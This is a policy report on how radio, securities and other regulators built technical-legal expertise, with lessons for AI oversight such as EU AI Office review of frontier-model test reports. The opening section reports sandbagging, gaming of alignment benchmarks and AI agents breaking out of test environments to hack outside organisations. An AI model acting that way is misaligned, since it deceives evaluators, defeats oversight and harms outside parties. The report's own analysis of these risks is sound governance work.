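# How telecommunications, environmental, cybersecurity and financial regulation built technical-legal expertise, and what AI governance can learn

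## What a regulator has to know about the technology it regulates

Technical-legal expertise is working knowledge of both a technology and the law that governs it. Regulators need it when a legal decision depends on a technical fact, such as whether one radio station drowns out another, whether a bank's risk model understates its likely losses, whether an old factory site is clean enough to build on, or whether a company took reasonable care to protect its customers' data. Governments have looked for people with this expertise since at least the 1920s. Since 2023, several governments have begun looking for people who have it in advanced AI, where most of those who understand the newest systems work for the companies that build them.

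### An official reads a test report

Suppose a company is releasing a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. It sends a report to an official at the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Most of the report covers model evaluations, which test what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold. The official must either accept the report as evidence that the company has met its duties or ask for more.

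The form of the report comes from the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted the Code, and companies may sign it to show that they obey the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A signatory promises that, by the time a model goes on the market, it will send the AI Office its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable, its test results, a description of how it ran and scored the tests, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company decides whether to release the model and needs no licence from the official, who judges whether its reasons are sound.

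Suppose the report deals with biological weapons. The company asked its model several hundred virology questions, the model scored below a threshold the company had set in advance, and the company concluded that the risk was acceptable.

Whether a virology quiz measures the risk is a technical question that law cannot answer. A model might do well on the quiz but be useless to someone in a laboratory, or do badly and still talk a novice through a procedure. Signatories may use other methods, such as human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argued that developers should have to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests: that they thought of all the serious threats, that the test task is a fair stand-in for the real one, and that the testers drew out what the model could do.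 It found that many of these assumptions could not yet be justified well. The risk that people lose control of an AI system is even harder to measure. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), there are no settled methods, and when a company reports good scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the model to game them.

A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers made too little effort. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, for example by giving it more computing time per question, better tools, more careful instructions or extra training on the task. A model may also underperform on purpose during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code's signatories promise elicitation that is at least "state of the art" and that matches the skill of the people likely to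 misuse the model. A lawyer can explain that this phrase sets a minimum and that the Code's glossary places it above best practice, but only someone who follows the research can say where the state of the art stood in the month of the test. An official needs both kinds of knowledge to apply the phrase. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the clause with the reported practice of eight developers, in details such as whether testers relaxed the limit on how much text a model could use in cybersecurity tests. Other checks are easier. The drafters thought at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and an official who learns that the testers had three days can ask why without reading code.

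The official then has to work out what the result means under the rule. Signatories draw up their own risk tiers, which must be measurable, be defined in terms of the model's capabilities and leave a safety margin for error. If the virology score falls just under the line, the official has to know how noisy the test is (a technical question), whether the company's margin was "appropriate" (both technical and legal) and what the company had committed to do on reaching the line (legal). The technical and legal answers can point to different conclusions. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the danger that AI speeds up research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that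 they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An engineer might stop at the low risk, but a lawyer applying a rule with thresholds also has to ask what follows from crossing one. The official has to check the company's reasons as well as its conclusion, because signatories promise the AI Office that they will support their conclusions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier report that put this risk at very low, found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion.

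Other questions look purely legal, such as what a company gains by signing the Code. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the effect as a presumption of conformity: regulators will assume that a company which follows the Code complies with the Act. The drafters wrote, however, that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Both can be true if evidence can overturn the presumption. The official then needs to know what evidence would be enough, which again requires understanding the tests.

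Another question is whether the Act covers an event at all. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews story, reports that the AI Office judged the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information. But research is exempt under the Act. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that people familiar with the matter thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, while legal experts doubted that the Act reached so far. The Commission was still reading the companies' replies. Lawyers need technical help to apply the exemption, because whether a test run that has reached the open internet is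 still research depends on what the agent did and what its engineers had allowed it to do.

### Three ways to combine the two kinds of knowledge

An agency can look for a hybrid practitioner, one person with both legal and technical knowledge. It can form a mixed team, in which lawyers and technical specialists make the decision together but each work within their own discipline. Or the law can let an outside expert settle the technical part by signing a certificate.

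American patent law has the clearest example of the hybrid practitioner. Anyone who wants to represent inventors before the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) must prove scientific or technical training and then pass the patent bar, an examination separate from the one that admits lawyers to practice. The USPTO's *General Requirements Bulletin* (2025) lists several dozen subjects, from aeronautical engineering to textile technology, in which a degree is enough. Applicants with other degrees can qualify with, for example, 24 semester hours of physics in courses meant for physics majors, with grades of C- or better. The USPTO normally gives no credit for mathematics, patent law or courses that relate technology to politics or policy. People with practical experience but no suitable degree can also qualify, usually by passing a general engineering examination.

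Engineers can register with the USPTO as patent agents without a law degree if they pass its examination, but lawyers who have studied only law cannot sit it. Registration covers every technical field, so someone who qualified with a botany degree may handle an application for a computer chip. The USPTO therefore checks for a general ability to follow technical material, and leaves practitioners and their clients to match the specialist to the invention.

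A degree requirement also depends on what universities teach. When the USPTO reviewed its list of qualifying degrees for patent bar admission in August 2026, it added biomedical science and left out AI. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Expands Category A Patent Bar Admission Criteria* (2026) reports that the office left out AI because in three years it had seen only one applicant with a degree in applied AI and none with a degree in AI alone, most universities did not yet award one, and the existing courses varied widely, some with a good deal of non-technical content. Any agency that required its own staff to have an AI qualification would face the same difficulty.

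A regulator can combine legal and technical expertise in a team instead of searching for the few people who have both. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes, a former member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describe an agency's lawyers writing questions that test how a language model interprets a legal duty, while its AI engineers automate the questions and score the answers on a large enough sample. Both men work for an AI company, Norm Ai, and their essay mainly argues for rules that make room for AI, but the same division of labour would serve a sceptical regulator equally well. Signatories of the EU Code make a similar commitment for their own evaluation teams, which must combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. The weakness of mixed teams is that a lawyer may approve the legal part and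 an engineer the technical part without either checking that the engineer tested the ability the rule is about.

The third arrangement moves the technical judgement outside the agency. Massachusetts, for example, lets private specialists called licensed site professionals certify that a polluted site is clean enough. Under the EU Code, independent evaluators must test the most advanced models in many cases, but their findings go into the company's report and the official still decides. The value of such findings depends on the terms on which the experts worked, so someone in the agency has to notice how those terms differ. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had worked only from the company's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions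 and they changed no conclusions. For the review of automated research that METR published about two weeks later, Anthropic shared extensive non-public data, and METR had the right to reveal whether the company had redacted anything.

It also matters who pays the expert. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that a June 2026 executive order has the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard for a model's cyber abilities and decide which models meet it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which take no money from developers, assess the standard and that the government keep the final decision.

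### How much is enough, and whose work it is

Under all three arrangements, somebody in the agency must be able to talk to specialists without being fooled. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this ability interactional expertise. People who have it can talk competently with specialists about their work without being able to do it, while people with contributory expertise can do the work itself. Collins had acquired interactional expertise over years spent among physicists who study gravitational waves. In one test, he and a physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, and the physicists who read the answers could not reliably tell which were the sociologist's.

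Interactional expertise lets the official with the virology report ask whether the testers gave the model extra training on the task, recognise an evasive answer, and know whom to call for a second opinion. It does not let the official rerun the test, so it offers little protection against a company whose figures are wrong. It also takes long contact with working specialists, which has to continue because the field changes.

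Andrew Abbott, another sociologist, explains why people fight over the arrangement itself. *The System of Professions* (1988) describes professions as rivals for jurisdiction, meaning an accepted claim to control a kind of work. A profession strengthens its claim by describing the problem in its own abstract terms. It may take over the work entirely, split it with another profession, or work under the other's direction. In patents, the settlement favours engineers who learn some law over lawyers who know no science. For AI, the contest is still open. A lawyer sees the virology report as a matter of compliance, a computer scientist sees it as a matter of measurement, and an auditor would see it as a claim by management that needs independent assurance. Whichever description wins will strongly influence who gets the posts and who sets the entrance requirements.

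### Pay, the revolving door and capture

Agencies that know whom they want may still be unable to hire them. Most governments pay officials by grade. The US General Schedule sorts most white-collar federal jobs into fifteen grades by difficulty and responsibility, with ten steps in each. Employees climb the steps largely through length of service, and the law caps pay at the top. Salary therefore depends on the post, whatever another employer would offer the person in it. For ordinary office work the gap is bearable, and job security and a pension help make up for it. When a skill suddenly becomes scarce, its market salary can double while the scale rises by a few per cent for everybody. A manager then cannot match an outside offer for one engineer without moving the post to a higher grade or using a special pay authority, a legal power to pay some staff above the ordinary scale. In the statement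 that opens Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety chapter wanted the Commission to follow the UK's AI Security Institute in paying technical staff well above the usual government rates.

When a regulator pays little and its staff are in high demand elsewhere, people move back and forth between the regulator and the firms it regulates, or those firms' advisers. This revolving door brings current knowledge into the agency, but it also raises the suspicion that officials go easy on a future employer or see the world as their last one did. The underlying worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees instead of the public's.

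In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel uses Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's 2013 distinction between strong and weak regulatory capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation. Under weak capture, the firms' influence makes the rules clearly worse than they could be, but the public still benefits from having them. Strong capture is therefore a reason to abolish the rule or agency, while weak capture is a reason to repair it.

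Von Knebel also describes information capture, in which firms flood a regulator with complex material or show it only selected evidence, until it bases its decisions on the industry's data alone. The official with the virology report is exposed to this. An honest official who cannot test the company's claims may accept the same report as one loyal to the company, and outsiders would find the two hard to tell apart.

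The usual safeguard against the revolving door is a cooling-off period, during which people who have left public office may not take certain jobs or lobby their former employer. Von Knebel points out that an agency that restricts its staff's later careers may fail to attract them in the first place, and it already pays less than the employers it competes with. Since about 2011, economists have gathered data on whether the revolving door does enough damage to justify making recruitment harder, with mixed results.

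Four fields have faced these problems long enough to leave a record of who joined the agencies, who left and what the agencies could do afterwards. Telecommunications has the longest record, because the United States has had a radio regulator since 1927, and the balance between its engineers and lawyers has shifted a great deal over that time. Financial regulation offers the nearest parallel to the virology report, because bank supervisors have had to judge quantitative models that the banks built and tested themselves. Environmental statutes led lawyers and engineers to work on the same cases, and some states later accepted outside certificates. Computer security and privacy law had almost no recognised practitioners in the mid-1980s, which is roughly where AI law stood in 2023. Most of the evidence is American, but this report uses British and European cases where they are better examples.

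## Radio and securities commissions hire engineers and accountants, 1927 to 1948

The first American radio statute gave officials almost no discretion. The Radio Act of 1912 required anyone who transmitted across state lines to hold a licence from the Secretary of Commerce, and Congress wrote it with ships and telegraph operators in mind. By the early 1920s there were so many stations that signals on the same frequency garbled one another, and the Secretary, Herbert Hoover, began to refuse licences. The Intercity Radio Company, which sent telegrams between New York and other cities, sued him. Hoover answered that every wavelength he could assign it would interfere with existing stations. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co.* (1923), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that he could choose the wavelength likely to cause the least interference but had to issue the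 licence.

Hoover then tried writing conditions into licences. Zenith, a radio manufacturer near Chicago, received one that let it broadcast for two hours a week, on Thursday nights, and only when General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. Zenith used another wavelength at other hours, and the government prosecuted. The judge in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926) ruled for the company because Congress had kept for itself the power to make radio regulations. The acting Attorney General, William Donovan, soon agreed. *The Shallow State* (Ernst, 2019) describes how, as a result, new stations appeared overnight, "air pirates" jumped between frequencies, and richer stations raised their power to drown out their neighbours.

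Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created a five-member Federal Radio Commission and allowed it to grant a licence only if doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". There were 733 broadcasters and 96 channels, six of them reserved for Canada. From the start, the commission needed engineers to predict which stations would interfere with each other, and lawyers because disappointed applicants could appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

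### Borrowed experts

The Federal Radio Commission had no legal division until June 1928 and no engineering division until August, according to its *Second Annual Report* (1928). In the meantime it borrowed a captain from the Navy, another from the Army's Signal Corps, a lawyer from the Justice Department and the head of the radio section at the Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. The commissioners reassigned the country's stations in June 1927, before either division existed. The new plan eased crowding in the big cities, but stations sharing a channel still spoiled reception in rural areas, and the commission received many complaints.

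When the divisions were finally set up, their heads were also on loan. J. H. Dellinger of the Bureau of Standards became chief engineer for a limited time, assisted by T. A. M. Craven, a Navy commander. Louis Caldwell, a Chicago lawyer, agreed to be general counsel on similar terms. The whole staff numbered 57. In 1930 the magazine Radio Broadcast counted three general counsels in eighteen months and two chief engineers, both borrowed.

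Congress then made the commission permanent and created a statutory post of chief engineer, filled by C. B. Jolliffe, also from the Bureau of Standards (Federal Radio Commission, *Annual Report Fiscal Year 1930*, 1930). In 1932 the commission more than doubled in size by absorbing the Commerce Department's Radio Division and its field staff, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting. The Communications Act of 1934 replaced the commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also took over the regulation of telephones and telegraphs.

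None of these engineers had trained for regulation, since no school taught it. They came from the armed forces, the Bureau of Standards and the universities, and they learned licensing by doing it.

### A licence fight, in numbers

When someone asked for a better frequency or more power, the commission notified the other stations on that frequency, and usually at least one of them opposed the request. The parties then argued over whether and where the new signal would spoil reception of the old one. By 1931 engineers were testifying at hearings from a common set of "empirical standards", which appear in the Federal Radio Commission's *Fifth Annual Report* (1931). Andrew Ring, a commission engineer, published a paper on them the next year. In 1937 Craven, by then the FCC's chief engineer, and Ring, his assistant, proposed firmer standards, which led to the FCC's *Standards of Good Engineering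 Practice Concerning Standard Broadcast Stations* (1939).

The *Standards* turned interference into arithmetic. Engineers measure the strength of a radio signal in microvolts per metre (µV/m), and it weakens with distance. Around each station the FCC drew a line where the signal had fallen to a set strength, and it protected reception inside that line. For one class of regional station, class III-A, the night-time line lay at 2,500 µV/m. On a shared frequency, the wanted signal had to be at least 20 times as strong as the unwanted one. The strongest unwanted signal that the FCC would tolerate at the line was therefore

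2,500 ÷ 20 = 125 µV/m.

If the unwanted signal exceeded that figure at least a tenth of the time, the interference was "objectionable". Interference was a harder problem at night, because signals then bounce off the upper atmosphere and come down hundreds of miles away.

The FCC worked through an example in which a proposed station stands 450 miles from an existing one. The new station's signal measures 124,000 µV/m a mile from its mast, which is about what 500 watts would produce. An FCC graph of average night-time signals gives 140 µV/m at 450 miles for a standard antenna that produces 100,000 µV/m at one mile. At the angle that matters for this distance, 15 degrees above the horizon, the proposed antenna radiates 1.3 times as strongly as the standard one. The signal reaching the existing station is therefore

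1.24 × 1.3 × 140 ≈ 225 µV/m.

The interfering signal of 225 µV/m is well above the limit of 125. If the existing station belongs to class III-A, its listeners would need a signal of 20 × 225 = 4,500 µV/m to hear it clearly. The FCC's tables put the 2,500 line of a one-kilowatt station about 25 miles out and the 4,000 line about 20 miles out. The 4,500 line would be closer still, so the station would lose more than a third of the area that the FCC meant to protect. The applicant's engineer could still save the application by designing a directional antenna that cut the signal toward the other station to 56 per cent of its original strength (125 ÷ 225).

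A lawyer could do this calculation but could not challenge the graph behind it, because the FCC treated the graph's curves as accurate unless a party produced measurements. The FCC also prescribed how to make those measurements. Engineers had to record the disputed signal on at least ten nights while also recording a second station for comparison. They filed the data as an affidavit, with the name, address and qualifications of whoever took the readings.

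The 20-to-1 ratio was partly a choice. A study reported in *Broadcasting* some years earlier found that the ratio needed to prevent interference varied widely among receiving sets. The FCC's engineers consulted manufacturers and other engineers, held hearings, ran field surveys and settled on a ratio. After that, parties could argue about whether a station met it without reopening the question of how much interference listeners should tolerate.

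### Judges ask for the facts

The commission still had to defend its decisions in court, but for most of the 1930s judges required little explanation. The Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*, a history by the federal courts' research agency, quotes a radio expert who in 1938 called the chances of a successful appeal "infinitesimal". The D.C. Circuit had overturned the radio regulators' findings only once in seven years.

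A dispute over a radio station in Saginaw, Michigan, changed what a commission had to put in writing. Two applicants each wanted to build a station there. The examiner who heard the evidence recommended the Saginaw Broadcasting Company, but the FCC chose its rivals, and the company appealed. In *Saginaw Broadcasting Co. v. Federal C. Com'n* (1938), the D.C. Circuit set out how a commission should reach a decision. The commission first weighs the evidence, such as field measurements and engineers' opinions, to determine the basic facts. The court's example of a basic fact was whether a new station would cause electrical interference, given the power and wavelength of the stations around it. From the basic facts the commission infers what the court called the ultimate fact, whether a licence would serve the public interest, and then it applies the statute. The court had already ruled in 1937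 that a commission could not simply repeat the statute's words as its finding. Now it required the basic facts in writing as well, because without them judges could not tell whether the evidence supported the decision.

The FCC's lawyers could no longer draft a sound opinion by themselves. If interference mattered to the outcome, they had to get a definite answer from the engineers and point to evidence for it. An applicant's lawyer had to get the engineer's measurements into the hearing record, because the court would not search the record for facts the commission had failed to find. As a result, lawyers and engineers normally worked together on licence cases.

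*Saginaw* is weaker evidence of a technical turn than it may appear. The FCC lost over the stations' broadcasting hours and the rivals' finances, and the engineering error came up only in passing. The FCC had said the company's engineer measured signals for eight hours over three nights, when the record showed seventeen hours over nine. The judges doubted that this and the other slips would have been enough to reverse the decision, but said they showed a lack of the careful attention due from "an unbiased body of experts". The rule also came from outside radio. Timberg's *Administrative Findings of Fact* traces it to Supreme Court cases of 1931 to 1935 about the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. In 1940 the Supreme Court also limited the D.C. Circuit's power, holding that once the judges had corrected a legal error, the FCC could decide how to rehear the case.

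### Radio law becomes a living

Lawyers disagreed over whether radio law was a separate field. The article in Radio Broadcast claimed that radio's legal problems were unique in the history of jurisprudence and that analogies failed. The *Journal of Radio Law*, published only from 1931 to 1932, was more cautious. According to the Federal Judicial Center, its first issue accepted that there was a new body of administrative law about who could use which frequency, but called it "slightly misleading" to speak of a separate branch of jurisprudence. Most of the rest was old law applied to new facts. For example, copyright law applied when a hotel piped a broadcast song into its rooms, and defamation law applied when a speaker on a network programme wrongly called a man an ex-convict.

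Ernst counted 101 lawyers who appeared before the Radio Commission in the early 1930s, 75 of whom had offices in Washington. In January 1936 the FCC set up a register of lawyers qualified to appear before it, and these lawyers soon formed the Federal Communications Bar Association, according to a history in Broadcasting (1950). Caldwell was its first president.

Caldwell's career in the new profession took him from private practice to the commission and back. His firm represented the *Chicago Tribune*, and he taught himself the principles of radio engineering when the newspaper's publisher acquired the radio station WGN. He became the commission's first general counsel in June 1928 and helped to carry out a national reallocation of frequencies, in which WGN received one of the most valuable licences in the country. He left after seven months to open his firm's Washington office, reportedly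 bringing in $50,000 in retainers, compared with his government salary of $10,000 a year.

Of the nine men who held the Radio Commission's four top legal posts, seven were representing private clients before the FCC by 1936. In 1933, Duke Patrick was general counsel one month and representing CBS the next. Paul Spearman and Arthur Scharfeld appeared for the commission in *Journal Co. v. Federal Radio Commission* (1931). In *Yankee Network v. Federal Communications Com'n* (1939), Spearman represented the company suing the FCC, and Scharfeld represented another company in the case.

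Clients paid former insiders partly for technical fluency but, in Ernst's account, mostly for access to things nobody wrote down. Engineering requirements were in print, but the public interest standard was what one general counsel called "a very elastic proposition". The commissioners seldom explained how they applied it, so lawyers learned their habits over lunch and in lifts. The revolving door was most valuable where the rules were vaguest, so clearer opinions might have done more to reduce former insiders' advantage than a cooling-off period.

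Engineers also moved between government and private work, though they had less confidential knowledge to sell. Craven left the Navy in 1930 to work as a consultant, came back as the FCC's chief engineer in 1935 and became a commissioner two years later. Jolliffe went to RCA, the parent company of the NBC network, in 1935. Ring left to found a consulting firm in 1941. By then C. M. Jansky Jr., a professor who had advised the Radio Commission in 1928, had run one in Washington for a decade. The consultants formed their own association in 1948, twelve years after the lawyers formed theirs.

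The FCC was a weak regulator at first, even though it had engineers. Its first chairman, Eugene Sykes, had not owned a radio when he joined the original commission. Senators lobbied openly for constituents. When a colleague asked Senator James Watson whether his appearance at a renewal hearing would carry more weight than an ordinary citizen's, Watson replied, "If it would not, I have lived in vain." Ernst dates the agency's recovery to 1939, when a new chairman, James Lawrence Fly, recruited able young lawyers from outside the radio bar. In 1941 the FCC limited the control that networks held over their affiliated stations, and in 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the rules. Ernst writes mainly about the lawyers and little about the engineers, but his account suggests that technical staff could not protect the agency without lawyers willing to resist politicians and networks.

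### The SEC leaves the checking to accountants

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) faced a similar problem after the 1929 crash and dealt with it differently. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies that sold shares to the public to publish their finances, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and required regular reports from companies listed on exchanges. In the Senate hearings of 1933, Colonel Arthur Carter, president of New York's society of certified public accountants, argued that his profession should check the companies' figures. A senator asked who would audit the auditors. "Our conscience," Carter said. Another asked whether the government could hire several hundred auditors itself, and Carter doubted that people in public practice would leave it for government jobs.

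Congress accepted the argument, and the 1933 Act required an independent public or certified accountant to certify a company's financial statements. Accountants were liable to investors for false statements in them unless they could show they had investigated with reasonable care. Congress could attach this legal duty to an existing profession because accountants already had state licences, examinations and large firms. It could not have done the same with radio engineers in 1927. The arrangement was also an early model for the certificates that states later accepted from outside environmental specialists.

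The SEC still needed people who could tell a good certificate from a bad one. In 1935 it appointed its first Chief Accountant, Carman Blough, who had taught accounting. His office judged questions that were both legal and technical, beginning with what "independent" meant. In 1937 the SEC refused to treat a firm as independent when one partner had put more than one per cent of his personal fortune into the client's shares. The commissioners could have written accounting rules themselves, but in 1938 they decided to presume that accounts were misleading if they rested on principles without "substantial authoritative support", which in practice left most of the rule-writing to the profession. Blough left that year for the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. His successor, William Werntz, had trained in law and taught accounting.

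Within months, a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins exposed the weakness of the system. Executives had invented about $19 million of the $87 million in assets on the balance sheet, including stock supposedly held in warehouses. Price Waterhouse had certified the accounts after checking the paperwork. Its auditors had not visited the warehouses, and the profession's standards at the time did not require this obvious check. In 1939 the accountants' national institute told its members to observe stocktaking and to confirm debts with the people who supposedly owed them. The SEC held hearings and pressed for reform, but it had not found the fraud. A regulator that relies on certificates depends on the tests behind them. The SEC did not build up its own quantitative staff until much later.

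### Landis and his critics

James Landis, who helped draft the 1933 Act and chaired the SEC from 1935 to 1937, wrote the best-known defence of expert commissions. In *The Administrative Process* (1938) he called them "our generation's answer to the inadequacy of the judicial and the legislative processes". He argued that judges saw an industry only when somebody sued, and heard only what the parties chose to tell them. A commission could watch the industry all year, start its own investigations and change its rules as it learned. Landis thought expertise came from this continuous attention, so he preferred many narrow agencies to a few broad ones. He also wanted the same body to make rules, investigate and decide cases, much as a company's management does. He thought courts should settle the questions lawyers are good at and leave the facts to the commission.

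Roscoe Pound, a former dean of Harvard Law School, attacked this view in the same year in a report for the American Bar Association's committee on administrative law, whose first chairman had been Caldwell. Pound called the trend "administrative absolutism". He complained that agencies tended to decide cases after private talks with one side, rely on reports that the parties never saw, and act as both prosecutor and judge. He thought expertise made these habits worse because officials who believed they already knew the answer had less reason to listen.

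The record of the 1930s partly supports both Pound and Landis. The FCC's early years fit Pound's description well, and its careless handling of the evidence in *Saginaw* is hard to reconcile with Landis's picture of patient specialists. But the problem was largely a lack of the continuity that Landis thought essential. Caldwell stayed at the Radio Commission for seven months, and Blough was Chief Accountant for less than three years. Landis himself left the SEC after three years to become dean at Harvard.

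In 1940 Congress passed a bill close to what the bar association wanted, but President Roosevelt vetoed it. The compromise, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, let commissions go on making rules and deciding cases, though in formal hearings it required every agency to state its findings on all material issues of fact and law, and its reasons for them. This extended the duty that *Saginaw* had placed on the FCC to the rest of the federal government.

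## The FCC loses engineers and lawyers take the senior posts, 1948 to 2026

In 1948, when Washington's consulting radio engineers formed their association, the FCC had 720 engineers, according to *FCC to get engineers?*, a TV Technology column from about 2010. The column gave no source for that figure and said the FCC had fewer than 300 engineers when it was written.

Firmer figures begin in 2003. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *FCC Management* (2009) that the FCC employed 310 engineers in 2003 and 280 in 2008. Around 2010 the German consulting firm WIK-Consult obtained counts of the FCC's three main professions through a freedom of information request. The agency had 268 engineers, 55 economists and 542 lawyers. Michael Marcus, a retired FCC engineer, was somewhat surprised by these figures when he relayed them in *Report on Staff Professions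 in National Telecom Regulatory Agencies*, because engineers had been the largest professional group for most of his career.

The latest figures, in the FCC's budget request for fiscal year 2027, count full-time posts by office rather than by profession. They put 71 of the 1,404 posts for 2026 in the Office of Engineering and Technology. Other engineers work in bureaus such as those that handle wireless, satellites and enforcement. If engineers still made up the same share of the staff as in 2008, the FCC would have a little over 200, but that is an extrapolation.

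| Year | Engineers | Economists | Lawyers | Source for professions | All staff (FCC budget figures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 720 | – | – | TV Technology | – |
| 2003 | 310 | 63 | – | GAO | 2,015 |
| 2008 | 280 | 54 | – | GAO | 1,776 |
| About 2010 | 268 | 55 | 542 | Marcus | 1,775 |
| 2026 | – | – | – | – | 1,404 |

The FCC's whole staff shrank between 2003 and 2008, and engineers remained at about 15 per cent of it. Their share had fallen steeply in the 55 years before 2003, for which there is no yearly series.

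WIK-Consult also compared the senior managers of ten telecoms regulators in Europe, the Americas and New Zealand. It classified 23 senior managers at the FCC by profession and found 22 lawyers, one engineer and no economists. Marcus suspected that the engineer was Julius Knapp, who headed the engineering office.

Marcus warned against reading too much into the comparison, because the ten agencies do different jobs. Canada's regulator had only seven engineers, but another part of the Canadian government managed the radio spectrum. The French regulator also left most spectrum policy to a separate agency. This caveat matters more for comparisons of total staff than for the FCC's senior ranks, since the FCC does manage spectrum and one would expect it to have more engineers near the top than a regulator that does not. However, lawyers may have held the senior posts for a long time. Marcus recalled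 that few engineers had policy positions even when engineers outnumbered everyone else.

### Why the FCC has fewer engineers

The engineers of 1948 had nearly all retired by the 1980s, and the FCC evidently did not replace many of them, partly because a licence came to need less of an engineer's time. In the 1930s, engineers argued over the reach of each proposed station. In 1994 the FCC began to auction licences, many of which cover a band of frequencies across a whole region. The winner of a regional licence can put its masts where it likes as long as the signal stays below a limit at the region's border, so the FCC does not have to check each mast.

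Auctions created work for economists, who design the bidding, and the sales have raised more than $233.5 billion. But the number of economists also fell, from 63 to 54 between 2003 and 2008. Their standing improved later, and in 2025 the Office of Economics and Analytics had 103 staff, compared with 74 in the Office of Engineering and Technology.

The FCC also did less technical research itself. Officials told GAO that the agency generally did not produce its own studies when writing a rule. Instead, companies and other interested parties submitted analysis, and their opponents criticised it. Relying on outside analysis saves money and works tolerably well if both sides have engineers, but it exposes the regulator to information capture if only one side does.

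Retirement and pay made the shortage of engineers worse. In 2009 the FCC expected 45 per cent of its supervisory engineers to be eligible to retire by 2011. In 2007 and 2008 it lost 30 engineers to retirement and hired 53, but 43 of those were at entry level. An FCC official told GAO that the bureaus had so few experienced engineers that more of the work had shifted to the engineering office. The FCC could not match private salaries, and unlike the main financial regulators it had no special pay authority. Late budgets from Congress also delayed hiring. For at least four years running, the FCC's economics office did not get its hiring money in time for the American Economic Association's annual meeting, where most new economists look for jobs.

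GAO advised the FCC to set targets for the expertise it needed and to track its progress. Officials replied that the agency was small and its needs changed quickly, so the departure of two people could leave a gap that the agency had not planned for. The FCC nevertheless agreed to include targets in its next staffing plan. Almost ten years later the plan was still unfinished, and GAO closed the recommendation as "Not Implemented".

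The number of field staff who track down interference kept falling, from about 300 in the 1990s to 108 in 2015, according to an FCC presentation quoted in Marcus Spectrum's *Should FCC Clean Up Its Spectrum Policy Backlog*. The Trump administration later set out to cut the federal workforce. In March 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, read out the names of 28 retiring staff at a public meeting, as Communications Daily's *FCC Hit by Wave of Retirements; Some Raise 'Brain Drain' Concerns* (2025) reported. Commissioner Anna Gomez said she was very concerned about a brain drain, and Carr said he was not. Two of the retirees had handled virtually all the FCC's work on political advertising for decades. By 28 April the FCC had 1,383 employees outside its inspector general's office, down from 1,461 at the start of the fiscal year, and another 67 had agreed to resign, most at the end of September.

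### The engineers' findings on power lines

GAO could not tell how much the loss of staff had hurt the FCC. In 2008, three-quarters of FCC employees thought the workforce had the skills to do its job, about the same share as in the rest of the government. An agency can also have competent engineers and still set their findings aside, as a dispute that began in 2003 suggests.

Several companies wanted to sell broadband over power lines (BPL), which sends internet data along electric lines. Some of the signal escapes as radio waves, at frequencies between 1.7 and 80 megahertz that ships, aircraft, emergency services and amateur radio operators also use. According to CommLawBlog's *Court to FCC Not Bad But Try Again* (2008), the amateurs said that the lines radiated along their whole length and would turn a city into a giant antenna. The BPL companies said the emissions came only from equipment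 on certain poles and were little stronger than those of an ordinary PC. In October 2004 the FCC allowed BPL but limited its emissions and required the companies to reduce power on frequencies where it caused harmful interference. The FCC called the remaining risk "small and manageable".

Whether a system met the limit could depend on one number. Below 30 megahertz the FCC set the limit at 30 metres from the line, but engineers often have to measure from closer in and calculate what the signal would be farther out. The FCC assumed that it would fall by 40 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance, which means that its strength drops with the square of the distance. The amateurs thought 20 decibels was closer to the truth, which means that the strength drops in simple proportion to distance. Suppose an engineer measures 270 µV/m at 10 metres. At 30 metres, three times as far away, the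 two assumptions give

40 decibels: 270 ÷ 3² = 30 µV/m

20 decibels: 270 ÷ 3 = 90 µV/m.

The FCC's figure made the same power line look three times quieter.

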